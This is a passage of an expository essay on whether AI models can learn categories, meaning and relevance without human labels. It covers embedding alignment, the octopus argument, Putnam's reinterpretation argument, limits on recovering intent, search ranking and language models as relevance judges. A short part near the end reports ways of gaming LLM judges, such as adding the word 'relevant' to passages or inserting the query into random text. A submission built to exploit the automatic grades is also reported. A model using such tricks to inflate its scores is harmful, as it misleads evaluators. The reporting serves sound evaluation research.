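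Round clouds of embeddings would fit each other after any rotation, so text must give the embeddings a lopsided shape that different models reproduce. Translated embeddings also keep some of the text's meaning. In a test on 50 emails from the energy company Enron, a language model judged that text reconstructed from the translated embeddings revealed information about up to 80% of the emails, depending on the pair of models.

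The method did worse further from its training data, which was search questions and Wikipedia text. On medical records, models with different underlying networks matched in only 1–60% of cases. With CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the range was 0–72%, even though all the test items were text. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. They limit their claim to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data.

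Matching images to words without paired examples is even harder. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched classes of images to their names using only the similarities within each set. The resulting classifier was right 51.1% of the time on a benchmark with ten classes, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Koepke and colleagues point out that such results come from restricted settings and do not carry over to large collections of real images and text.

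The categories that image and text models both find without labels seem to be about as coarse as common nouns and broad topics. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) supports this with a different method. It assigns each word the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, and does the same for the classes of an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately aligned one model's directions with another's, including those for words and classes left out of the fitting. Models trained on the same kind of data can agree on much finer distinctions. Different language models could therefore plausibly separate invoices from holiday plans in an inbox without labels, and perhaps find many of the same subtopics.

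### Agreement with people

None of these scores involves a person's judgement. Two models could agree perfectly on grouping emails by sender while the owner sorts by project.

Models can also agree because they learned from similar photographs and captions, which people made and chose to put online. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers favour designs that run well on the available hardware and often try to build systems that perform like humans. Ramidi and Scharp argue that the shared structure may reflect human conditions on Earth rather than some deeper level of reality. If so, human categories would be more likely to appear in models, but partly because people had supplied them through the data.

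Even when two models respond to the same cases, it can be unclear what their shared category is. Suppose both group genuinely urgent emails with scams that demand immediate payment. The category could be "urgent", with the scams included by mistake, or it could be "worded urgently", which fits all the emails. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the kind of similarity measure behind the Platonic hypothesis cannot resolve it. Someone has to decide whether the scams count as errors.

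People do not always agree with each other either. A comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes did not exist. The navigators and anthropologists had similar brains and could look at the same sea, but had learned to navigate with different tools.

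Direct comparisons with people give some support to the optimistic view. Huh and colleagues found that the patterns in which colours occur together, in images or in text, roughly reproduce how similar people perceive those colours to be. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Du and colleagues that used 4.7 million judgements about which object in a group was the odd one out, across 1,854 objects. The judgements of ChatGPT-3.5 and a Gemini model produced dimensions that aligned closely with those from human judgements. But ChatGPT had already been trained on human feedback, so its result doesn't show what a model would learn without it.

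Models also have a good chance of learning colours and everyday objects without labels. Another comment on Wentworth's post argues that a concept can be natural in his sense only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. That condition seems more likely to hold for "trees" than for "justice", which may also depend on human instincts and their evolutionary history.

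## What text alone reveals about meaning

Many of the judgements people want from a language model depend on what words mean, and "meaning" covers at least three things. A friend might email you, "Rosso gets cold in winter." The word "cold" has a role among other words, as the opposite of "warm" and a frequent companion of "winter". "Rosso" refers to something outside the language, a particular restaurant. The friend also intends something by the message, perhaps that you should book a table somewhere else.

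Text alone might be enough for one kind of understanding but not for others. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, argue that much of the dispute about whether language models understand comes from treating understanding as a single thing. In one of their examples, a person carrying something heavy approaches a door and calls out "door!" Someone who answers "yes, it is" knows the word and what it refers to, but has missed the request to open it.

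Researchers disagree about whether text alone can give a model some real understanding of language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought it could.

### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument against this. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

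The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often replied that way. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here.

Their argument has four steps:

1. The meaning of an expression is its link to what people use it to communicate, which concerns something outside language.
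2. The training data of a language model contain only the expressions.
3. The expressions alone don't carry enough information to recover the links.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads.

"Climbing towards NLU" treats meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that e can evoke, and understanding as the process of getting from e to i. In the paper's thought experiment, an octopus that has learned only from the text of two people's messages cannot help when one of them asks how to fend off a bear. The paper predicts that because people constantly have new things to say, a learner that knows only patterns among expressions will eventually reply in a way that shows it doesn't understand them.

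Bender and Koller's prediction has held up less well than their argument. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice. Sahlgren and Carlsson had expected something like this. They asked what would happen if the octopus had spent twenty years reading all the traffic on a transatlantic internet cable, including a great deal about sticks and bears. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, adds that Bender and Koller also expected arithmetic to be out of reach, and small networks have since learned to add. He thinks they underestimated inductive bias. Countless theories of life on the islands fit the messages, but a learner that prefers simple theories can discard most of them.

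Failing the test wouldn't prove much either. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) point out in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* that people can fail such tests too. B might understand every word of A's message and still not know how to fight a bear.

### Reinterpreting every word at once

A model could give excellent answers even if the text left open what its words refer to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a general argument for this in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). For example, in a world with only three objects, a coconut, a short rope and a bear, we could shift what every word stands for.

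| Expression | Usual reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the coconut" | The coconut | The rope |
| "the rope" | The rope | The bear |
| "the bear" | The bear | The coconut |
| "is round" | True of the coconut only | True of the rope only |

"The coconut is round" is true on both readings, because it correctly describes the coconut on the usual reading and the rope on the shifted one. "The bear is round" is false on both.

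This works for any number of objects. Let π be a permutation, a rule that sends each object to an object so that every object is sent to exactly once. If a name referred to x, let it now refer to π(x). If a predicate was true of certain objects, let it now be true of the objects π sends them to. The new predicate is then true of π(x) exactly when the old one was true of x. Relations such as "heavier than" change in the same way. Sentences about all or some objects also keep their truth values, because π leaves no object out. Since every sentence keeps its truth value, even a text containing every true sentence would fit both readings. The rotated factors behind a set of images cause the same problem.

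Adding a sentence that explains what "coconut" refers to doesn't settle the matter, because the words in the explanation, including "refers", can be reinterpreted too. Putnam used this argument against philosophers who thought that causal links between words and things fix reference. Many of them answer that the links fix reference whether or not anyone describes them.

The argument also works only if every word can be reinterpreted. Suppose something outside the text fixes the usual meaning of "heavier than", and the text says that the bear is heavier than the coconut and the coconut is heavier than the rope. Then only one matching of the three names to the three objects makes both statements true.

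This matters for another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a model receives a large body of text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing that connects them. They thought the model could not answer a question such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. But the experiment that matched classes of images to their names without paired examples did much better than chance. Unpaired photographs therefore carry some information about reference, though matching classes to names falls far short of counting the jumping dogs.

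### Meaning without reference, and reference without experience

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first step of the octopus argument. They argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. This is plausible for "justice" or "prime number", which nobody learns by having someone point at an example, and text contains many of the relevant relations. They conclude that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, but that we can tell only by examining how a model's internal states relate to one another, not from its training data alone.

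Text may be able to teach a model that restaurants take bookings and that people avoid cold ones. But people can use two words in the same way even though the words refer to different things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and lakes contain a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both say the same things about "water". Their word still refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, because each has a history of use for the local liquid.

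Mandelkern and Linzen think that a language model's words, like a person's, could get their reference from the history of their use. They describe a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence claiming that he proved arithmetic incomplete, when in fact Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. His word refers to Peano, even though his one belief fits Gödel better, because he learned the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone, because they have no such connection to him.

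A language model's training text comes from the same community, so it is more than bare expressions. The second step of the octopus argument leaves out the text's history. It is less clear whether a model belongs to the community in the right way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that inheriting a name requires the intention to keep using it for the same thing. Someone who hears "Peano" and gives the name to a cat has not kept its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a very light, implicit intention must be enough, because small children refer to things without any theory of how names work. They leave open whether models have even this kind of intention.

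Whether a model's words refer to things matters less for sorting cases than it seems to. Mandelkern and Linzen also discuss people who cannot tell elms from beeches. If such a person points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false because "beech" refers to beeches, but this doesn't help the person sort trees. Similarly, a model's word "urgent" could refer to urgency even if the model can't tell which emails are urgent. Bender and Koller were mainly asking whether a model can learn the links between words and things, and a word's history doesn't answer that because the model has no access to it.

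### What assertions can teach

A learner without such access has to rely on traces of meaning in the text itself. Text contains many of these because its writers meant something by it and usually tried to say what was true. For example, "Manny is the cat" indicates that two expressions refer to the same animal. Programmers leave such traces more systematically when they test their code with assertions, such as a line stating that x equals 3, which they normally expect to hold. Bender and Koller accept that these tests provide some of the missing connection, but say that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret them.

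*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much meaning an ideal learner could get from assertions. The learner may choose any two expressions and any surrounding text, and an oracle tells it whether the two have the same value in that context. This gives the learner much more help than a real corpus would. After finitely many questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, must then use these representations to decide correctly whether two expressions have the same value in every context. If this is possible, the learner can *emulate* the language's semantics.

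A learner can work out from text alone which expressions mean the same thing when every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, a property that Merrill and colleagues call *strong transparency*. Sums of whole numbers are an example. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at the first match, "8", and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. "5+3" gets the same position because its first match is also "8". The search always ends because the list includes the original expression.

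This no longer holds when a language has variables, because x can be 3 in one program and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of simple languages in which emulation is impossible. Each language has its own hidden number M, which may be infinite. Its programs contain some number n and a function that returns True if n is less than M. The learner has to represent the function and the word "True" well enough to tell in which programs the two are equal.

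Suppose M is infinite, so the two are always equal. The learner makes queries about various programs, always receives the answer "equal", and stops. If the largest n it queried was 1,000, a language with M = 1,001 would have produced the same answers and therefore the same representations. But at n = 1,001 the function returns False in that language and True in the one where M is infinite, so the representations must be wrong for at least one of them. The same argument holds for any finite number of queries, with a larger M where needed.

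This result is narrower than the claim that text cannot teach meaning. If M is known in advance, emulation is easy. If n has a maximum, the learner can find M, or establish that it exceeds the maximum, by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for n up to a million. The impossibility depends on demanding perfect answers for programs of unlimited length, a standard that people don't meet either. Merrill and colleagues expect a similar result for natural language, where what words such as "that" mean can depend on the surroundings as well as the text, but they don't claim to have proved one.

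Even successful emulation doesn't determine what expressions refer to. The learner can identify "2+6" and "5+3" as having the same value, but it represents that value by a position in a list of strings, and nothing in its answers connects that position to eight objects of any kind.

### A limit on recovering what a speaker intends

What a speaker intends can change from one occasion to the next while the words stay the same. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, use information theory to work out how often anyone could recover it from the words alone. Let M now be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, which covers everything else that speaker and listener share, including the earlier conversation. Then

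H(M|U) = H(M|U, C) + I(M; C|U)

where H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance. Part of it, H(M|U, C), would remain even for a listener who also knew the context. The rest, I(M; C|U), is the uncertainty that the context removes.

Suppose you and a friend discuss four restaurants on the phone, and the friend then emails, "Book the one we agreed on." You know which one from the call, but someone who sees only the email has four equally likely possibilities. Their uncertainty about the meaning M given the email U is H(M|U) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. Knowing the call C removes that uncertainty, so H(M|U, C) = 0 and I(M; C|U) = 2 bits. The email would be the same whichever restaurant the friend meant, so any guess based on it alone has a 25% chance of being right.

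Cheng and Cotterell's theorem covers less tidy cases. If there are k possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(k − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. With four restaurants and p = 0.25, H₂(p) is 0.81 and the right-hand side is 1 − 1.19/1.58, or 0.25, so the formula gives the same answer as common sense. The limit applies to anything computed from the utterance, including the internal states of a model that has trained on unlimited text.

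Cheng and Cotterell first checked the formula on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen words. Ten of the words each had one fixed meaning. The meaning of the other five could not be inferred at all from the word alone, but the word and its context together determined it exactly. Cheng and Cotterell varied how often speakers used the fixed words and trained small networks to recover the meaning from the word alone. Accuracy rose as the fixed words were used more often, and it stayed below the ceiling in all six languages.

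A correct theorem guarantees that much, so it is more informative to compare the ceiling with the best achievable accuracy. The ceiling can be well above it. If speakers use fixed words 40% of the time, the best possible guesser gets all of those right and a tenth of the others, for a total of 46%, while the formula gives a ceiling of about 66%.

The Mandarin experiment has a similar gap. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell tested whether a decoder could recover the pronoun from a model's internal state, using about 905,000 television subtitles with one pronoun each, which was left out in 20.3% of them. A simple baseline that copies the pronoun when it is present and guesses "I" when it is missing was right 85% of the time. The six models did not do considerably better,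 and the ceiling was about 94%. If copying always works, the baseline gets about a quarter of the missing pronouns right, while a decoder at the ceiling would get about 70% right.

Cheng and Cotterell suggest that viewers fill the gap from the picture and the social situation. That is plausible, but the previous line of dialogue could also have helped, since the models saw each subtitle on its own. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell accept that larger ones might come closer to the ceiling. The ceiling is also uncertain. They count only 13 possible forms of utterance, one for each of 12 pronouns and one for none. If the calculation uses only those forms, a model that reads the whole subtitle could exceed the ceiling, because the other words can also give clues.

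The colour test used a game in which two people see the same three colour chips and one describes a target for the other to click. It included only the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. A decoder had to use the description alone to place the target within 0.2 of its true position in a colour space whose three axes each run from 0 to 1. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and all six models scored below it.

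The proof of this version of the theorem has a gap. It divides the space into cells around points at least 0.4 apart and assumes that any guess within 0.2 of the true value falls in the same cell as that value. But if the points are at 0 and 0.4 on a line, the border between their cells is at 0.2. If the true value is 0.19, a guess of 0.21 is only 0.02 off but lands in the wrong cell. The 70% is therefore better read as an estimate than a proven limit. The theorem for separate meanings, such as restaurants or pronouns, doesn't depend on this step.

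### Where the context can come from

Cheng and Cotterell's limit applies to an utterance without its context, but people usually give a language model some of the context, such as the whole email thread. If an earlier message rules out two of the four restaurants, the best possible accuracy doubles to 50%. If the friend writes the next day, "See you at Rosso," it rises to 100%. In general, extra text T lowers the remaining uncertainty from H(M|U) to H(M|U, T). Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to future work, so their experiments don't show how much of the missing information longer text would supply.

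Some context is never written down. There may be no record of what was said on the phone, and the players in the colour game had no reason to describe chips that both could see. Images can fill such gaps, but only if the model receives them along with the utterance. Three of Cheng and Cotterell's six models had been trained on images as well as text, and two of those had also been trained on instructions. These three had no clear advantage with the pronouns, because the test gave them only the subtitle. If a model had also been given the three colour chips, it would have had the same information as the listener, who clicked the right chip in every round that the researchers kept.

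Human feedback during training has the same limitation. From thousands of people's ratings, a model can learn how speakers usually intend a phrase, which brings it closer to the ceiling, but it cannot learn which restaurant your friend has in mind today. For that, it needs information from the occasion itself. A recording of the phone call could provide it, even though nobody on the call was trying to train or correct a system.

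Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from photographs, eye movements or records of successful dialogues, to the extent that these reveal what people intend. But they cite evidence that children need other people to learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from brief sessions with a speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object, but not from someone behind a screen.

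These studies concern children, and a model that reads far more text than any child hears may not need the same help. They also show that observation and human input can be hard to separate, because an adult who notices what a toddler is looking at and names it gives the child something very close to a label.

Interaction also lets a system get context when it needs it. An assistant that can ask "Which restaurant?" can remove all the uncertainty with a one-word answer. Your friend would probably give that answer to get a table, as they would to a person, and not to shape the assistant's behaviour. In other cases there may be no substitute for asking. If your friend changed their mind after the call and told nobody, even a complete recording would point to the wrong restaurant. Cheng and Cotterell's experiments leave out such cases. They assume that context usually settles the meaning, and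 they built their artificial languages and filtered the colour game so that it always did.

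## Relevance and its dependence on purpose

Suppose two people type "heat pump noise" into a search engine. Anna wants to complain to the council because her neighbour's heat pump keeps her awake, while Ben wants to buy a quiet one.

| Document | About heat pump noise | Useful to Anna | Useful to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test of twelve models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guide to complaining about a neighbour's heat pump | Yes | Yes | No |
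| Engineer's account of why compressors hum | Yes | No | No |
| Council's general form for noise complaints | No | Yes | No |

In information retrieval, the study of search, a document has *topical relevance* if it is about the subject of the query. It has *situational relevance* if it helps with the searcher's task or problem. Saracevic (2007), reviewing thirty years of work on relevance, adds *cognitive relevance*, which depends on what the searcher already knows. For example, Ben has no use for a noise test that he read yesterday. Saracevic treats relevance as a relation, so a document is always relevant *to* something, just as two bags are always similar in some respect.

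Researchers disagree about whether a document like the complaint form counts as relevant. Some hold that a document must be on the topic before it can be useful, which would exclude the form even though Anna needs it. Others accept that a document can be relevant without being on the topic. Saracevic calls topical relevance "weak" and the wider kind "strong", and thinks search systems mostly deliver the weak kind.

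The difference between Anna and Ben limits how well any search engine can rank documents from the query alone. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or nDCG, is a standard measure of a ranking. In its simplest form, a document with grade g at rank i contributes g/log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by the best total possible. This example leaves out the form and gives useful documents a grade of 1 and the rest 0. If the engine returns the noise test, the engineer's account and the guide, in that order, Ben's score is 1 and Anna's is 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5. If half the people who type this query are like Anna and half are like Ben, the best fixed ranking puts the test and the guide in the top two places. One group then scores 1 and the other 1/log₂ 3 = 0.63, for an average of 0.82. A better algorithm cannot raise this average without information about the searcher.

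### Ranking without judges

Programs can estimate topical relevance quite well without anyone judging documents. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engineers still use, only counts words. For each query word t, it adds

IDF(t) · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

where f is how often the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants, typically about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(t) is roughly the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more.

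Suppose that "heat" occurs in 50,000 of a collection's million documents, "pump" in 10,000 and "noise" in 20,000. Their weights are about 3.0, 4.6 and 3.9. A document of average length that uses each word three times scores 11.5 × 1.57, or about 18. The council's form, which uses "noise" ten times and neither of the other words, scores 3.9 × 1.96, or about 8. The formula therefore ranks the form well below the engineer's account, which is no use to Anna. If the guide and the engineer's account use the query words equally often, they tie.

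Links between web pages supply another signal. Google's PageRank gives page p the score

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d Σ PR(q)/out(q)

where N is the number of pages, the sum covers the pages q that link to p, out(q) is the number of links on q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page scores well if high-scoring pages with few other links point to it. People place most links for their own reasons, so PageRank needs no new labels but does use old human verdicts. Those verdicts concern the page in general. A page's score is the same for Anna and Ben, and indeed for every query.

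Neural networks can also match documents that use different words for the same thing. A *dense retriever* turns queries and documents into embeddings and returns the documents closest to the query. Contriever learns its embeddings without labelled queries. As *IR Models and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) explains, it builds matching pairs from single documents, for example by taking two random excerpts of the same text, and learns to tell them from excerpts of other texts. For an excerpt a with partner a⁺, training minimises

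−log [exp(s(a, a⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, x)/τ)]

where s is the similarity of two embeddings, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the partner and the excerpts from other documents. The method assumes that passages from one document are relevant to each other. This is a reasonable stand-in for sharing a topic, but it contains nothing about why someone would search for the passage.

*Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021) introduced Contriever and compared it with BM25 on BEIR, a benchmark of many retrieval data sets. Contriever was competitive on all but two of the sets in recall at 100, the share of relevant documents that appear among the first 100 results. BM25 ranked the first ten results better, as measured by nDCG, and had a large lead on questions about COVID-19, perhaps because word counting needs no training to find a new and rare name.

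*Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Relevance-Aware Contrastive Pre-Training* (2023) describes a later version of Contriever that beat the original on 10 of 15 data sets, but BM25 remained competitive. In the paper's question-answering tests, Contriever's recall was 67.8% and BM25's was 62.9% on one set of questions, but on trivia questions BM25 had the higher recall, at 76.4% to Contriever's 73.9%.

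Supervised retrievers learn from queries that people have paired with relevant documents. They do best where such pairs are plentiful, but in a new field without training data they often perform worse than BM25. Contriever, trained first without labels and then on labelled pairs, reached an average recall at 100 of 67.1% on BEIR, compared with a previous best of 65.0%. Labels therefore improve the ranking, but a program can judge topical relevance fairly well without them.

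### Clicks

Search engines also record which results people click. People click because they want to read a result, so their clicks cost the company almost nothing to collect, and the clicks can reflect each person's own knowledge and tastes. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) places clicks at the cheap, imprecise end of a scale, with paid crowd workers in the middle and expert assessors at the other end.

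The best-known problem is *position bias*: people look at the top results more than the lower ones, so a high rank produces clicks by itself. A common model is

P(click) = P(person looks at that rank) × P(person clicks, having looked).

Suppose everyone looks at the first search result and 20% click it, while only 20% look at the fifth and 60% of those click. Out of 100 searches, the first result gets 20 clicks and the fifth gets 12, even though people who see the fifth are three times as likely to click. Dividing each result's clicks by the number of people who looked at it corrects the error. To estimate how many looked, engineers can swap results at random in a small share of searches and see how the clicks change.

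Even corrected clicks don't show whether people found what they needed, since a misleading title also attracts clicks. Pooled clicks also favour the majority. If seven in ten people who search for "heat pump noise" want to buy a heat pump, a ranking trained on everyone's clicks will put the noise test above Anna's guide. Her own earlier searches might reveal what she wants, but using them raises privacy concerns.

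### Human assessors

To compare search systems fairly, researchers need a fixed set of documents, queries and relevance judgements. The main source of these sets is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since the early 1990s. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the process. Teams run their systems on the same search tasks, called topics. NIST merges every team's top results into a pool, and the person who invented the topic reads the pool and decides which documents are relevant. For a typical task, six contractors work for two to four weeks.

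This procedure greatly simplifies relevance. The assessor usually equates relevance with being on topic, judges each document separately, and stands in for all users. Soboroff notes that even the assessor is predicting which documents would belong in a report that nobody will write.

People often disagree about whether a particular document is relevant, but in 1998 Ellen Voorhees found that this hardly changes which retrieval systems score higher. When scores are averaged over many documents and topics, the ranking of systems can stay the same despite a lot of disagreement, as long as the disagreement doesn't favour particular systems. For example, if one assessor finds 40% of system A's results relevant and 30% of system B's, a more lenient one may find 60% and 50%, which still ranks A above B.

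Soboroff and two colleagues then tried an extreme case and labelled pooled documents as relevant at random. The resulting ranking of systems partly matched the official one, but the best systems scored like the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained this by showing that, in one TREC collection, an average of 11 systems had returned each relevant document, but only 3 had returned each irrelevant one. Random labels therefore gave higher scores to systems that returned what the others returned, and lower scores to the best systems because they found relevant documents that the rest had missed.

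### Language models as assessors

Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models alongside human labellers since late 2022. Its engineers chose the model and instructions to match a small sample of real searchers' preferences, and reported that its labels were more accurate than those of any outside labeller. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) released an open tool that reproduces the method. The tool prompts a model to consider the likely intent behind a query and grade a passage from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing at least part of an answer).

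In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tested the tool at TREC 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nineteen teams had submitted 77 sets of results. For 27 topics, NIST assessors and the model graded the same passages independently. The researchers ranked the submissions by each set of grades and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. When they ranked submissions by nDCG for the first 20 results, averaged over topics, τ was 0.89, so about 5.5% of pairs swapped places. When they computed τ separately for each topic and averaged the values, the result was only 0.55.

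The model was also more lenient than the assessors. On an average topic with 332 passages, it graded 108 as irrelevant, while the assessors graded 172 as irrelevant. Both gave the top grade to 263 passages, but the model also gave it to another 384 that the assessors put one grade lower.

Some of these disputes concern what the searcher meant. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, the model gave full marks to a passage about batteries and light bulbs, while the assessor gave it none. For "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", the assessor gave full marks to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish descent, but the researchers agreed with the model's lower score. The queries came from Bing's logs, so the assessors also had to guess their purpose. The original searchers could have settled the matter, but they took no part. The study also had no second human assessor,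 so it is hard to say whether the model disagreed with people more than they would have disagreed with each other.

Other studies have found the same gap between grading documents and ranking systems. In the 2024 LLMJudge challenge, teams used models to grade 4,423 query-passage pairs from an earlier TREC. *LLMJudge* (2024) reports that most entries ranked systems similarly but varied much more in Cohen's kappa, which measures their agreement with people on individual passages. Rahmani and colleagues later released 42 sets of these grades, produced with simple instructions, fine-tuned models and combinations of several judges. They also found that the system rankings were consistent but that the judges differed in how they scored passages.

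*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) measures agreement about single documents with Krippendorff's α, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Models given no examples scored between about 0.33 and 0.58, and GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.40 to 0.54 when only the instructions changed. Neither larger models nor models trained to reason were consistently better, so the study suggests that the difficulty lies in where to set the threshold for relevance. It favours training a separate classifier for each topic.

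Whether labels from models and people produce similar rankings of retrieval systems also depends on the measure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews work on Portuguese collections in which the two sets of labels gave similar rankings by nDCG, but not by precision or recall over the first ten results.

A clearer statement of the purpose seems to help, judging by the title of *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026). For Anna, this might be "I want to report a neighbour's heat pump to the council." With it, a judge could give the complaint form a high grade, which the three-word query alone does not justify.

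### Circularity, manipulation and the ceiling

Soboroff opposes using these grades as the answer key. He argues that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving it, so a model that judges well could be used as the search system. Testing other systems against the model's grades then measures how closely they resemble the model. If the model misjudges one document in ten, a system that ranks every document as the users would want loses marks on those documents, while a copy of the model gets full marks. The test therefore can't show that any system is better than the model.

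Soboroff accepts that an answer key written by people also limits the performance a test can measure, but he considers this the right limit because search systems exist to serve people.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) re-examined the TREC 2024 results in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Weak submissions are easy to tell apart, which raises the overall correlation. Among the 20 best systems by human grades, τ fell to 0.51, so the model and the assessors disagreed about the order of roughly a quarter of pairs. Anyone claiming to have improved on the best existing system depends on these comparisons. The analysis covered only 27 topics and gave no error bars, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

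Clarke's team built one submission to exploit the automatic grades. They pooled results from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade the passages and compare the best ones in pairs, and submitted the resulting order. The submission ranked 5th by the automatic grades and 28th by the assessors' grades.

Honest teams could cause a similar problem by adding a language model to their systems. Clarke and Dietz simulated this by re-sorting every submission using UMBRELA's grades, which improved the submissions according to human grades. But UMBRELA, which had been a useful judge of relevance, became less reliable when it scored systems that used its judgements. The τ between its ranking and the human one fell to 0.63 for the top 60 systems and to −0.40 for the top five. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 according to UMBRELA, but between 0.68 and 0.72 according to people.

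The documents themselves can also be manipulated. Rahmani and colleagues describe experiments in which models were more likely to accept a passage as relevant when the word "relevant" was added to it, or when the query was inserted into otherwise random words.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which shares many of these concerns, also considers the replies that the judge might need too much computation to run as a search engine, or might have information that the systems under test lack. The first reply is weak, because a system can use the model to re-sort only its top few results, as in Clarke and Dietz's simulation. The second is better. Soboroff himself allows that a judge with extra knowledge can provide a useful measurement, though when that knowledge includes existing human judgements on the same topics, people have supplied part of the answers.

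Upadhyay and colleagues claim only that automatic grades can replace manual ones for ranking whole submissions in evaluations like TREC's. They also found no clear benefit from having assessors filter or edit the model's grades. These findings support using a model's grades for routine comparisons of independent systems, but not for scoring systems trained on those same grades.

### The frame problem

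Search starts with a query, which narrows down what could matter, but in most situations nobody provides one. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a technical version of this difficulty, the *frame problem*. A program that uses logic to reason about moving a cup needs an efficient way to conclude that the walls keep their colour and the door stays where it was. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts how logicians such as Murray Shanahan worked on formal solutions, while philosophers took up the broader question of how a mind finds the few relevant facts among all those it knows.

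Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem of deciding what is relevant with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, as it starts a proof about how often the wheels will turn. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences, runs out of time while listing thousands of things to ignore. Jerry Fodor, quoted in *Machines of Meaning* (2024), called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

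Even in chess, there are too many possible sequences of moves to check them all. With about 30 options at each of 60 moves, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives this example and argues that values act as filters, because a creature that wants something can ignore whatever has no bearing on it.

### Does relevance require needs?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further. Together with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, one of the paper's authors, they argue that picking out what is relevant, which they call *relevance realisation*, is something only living things can truly do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

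1. Organisms live in a "large world". Nobody can list in advance everything in it that might matter, and the things that matter have no property in common.
2. Before solving a problem, an organism has to frame it by settling on a goal, some possible actions and the features to attend to.
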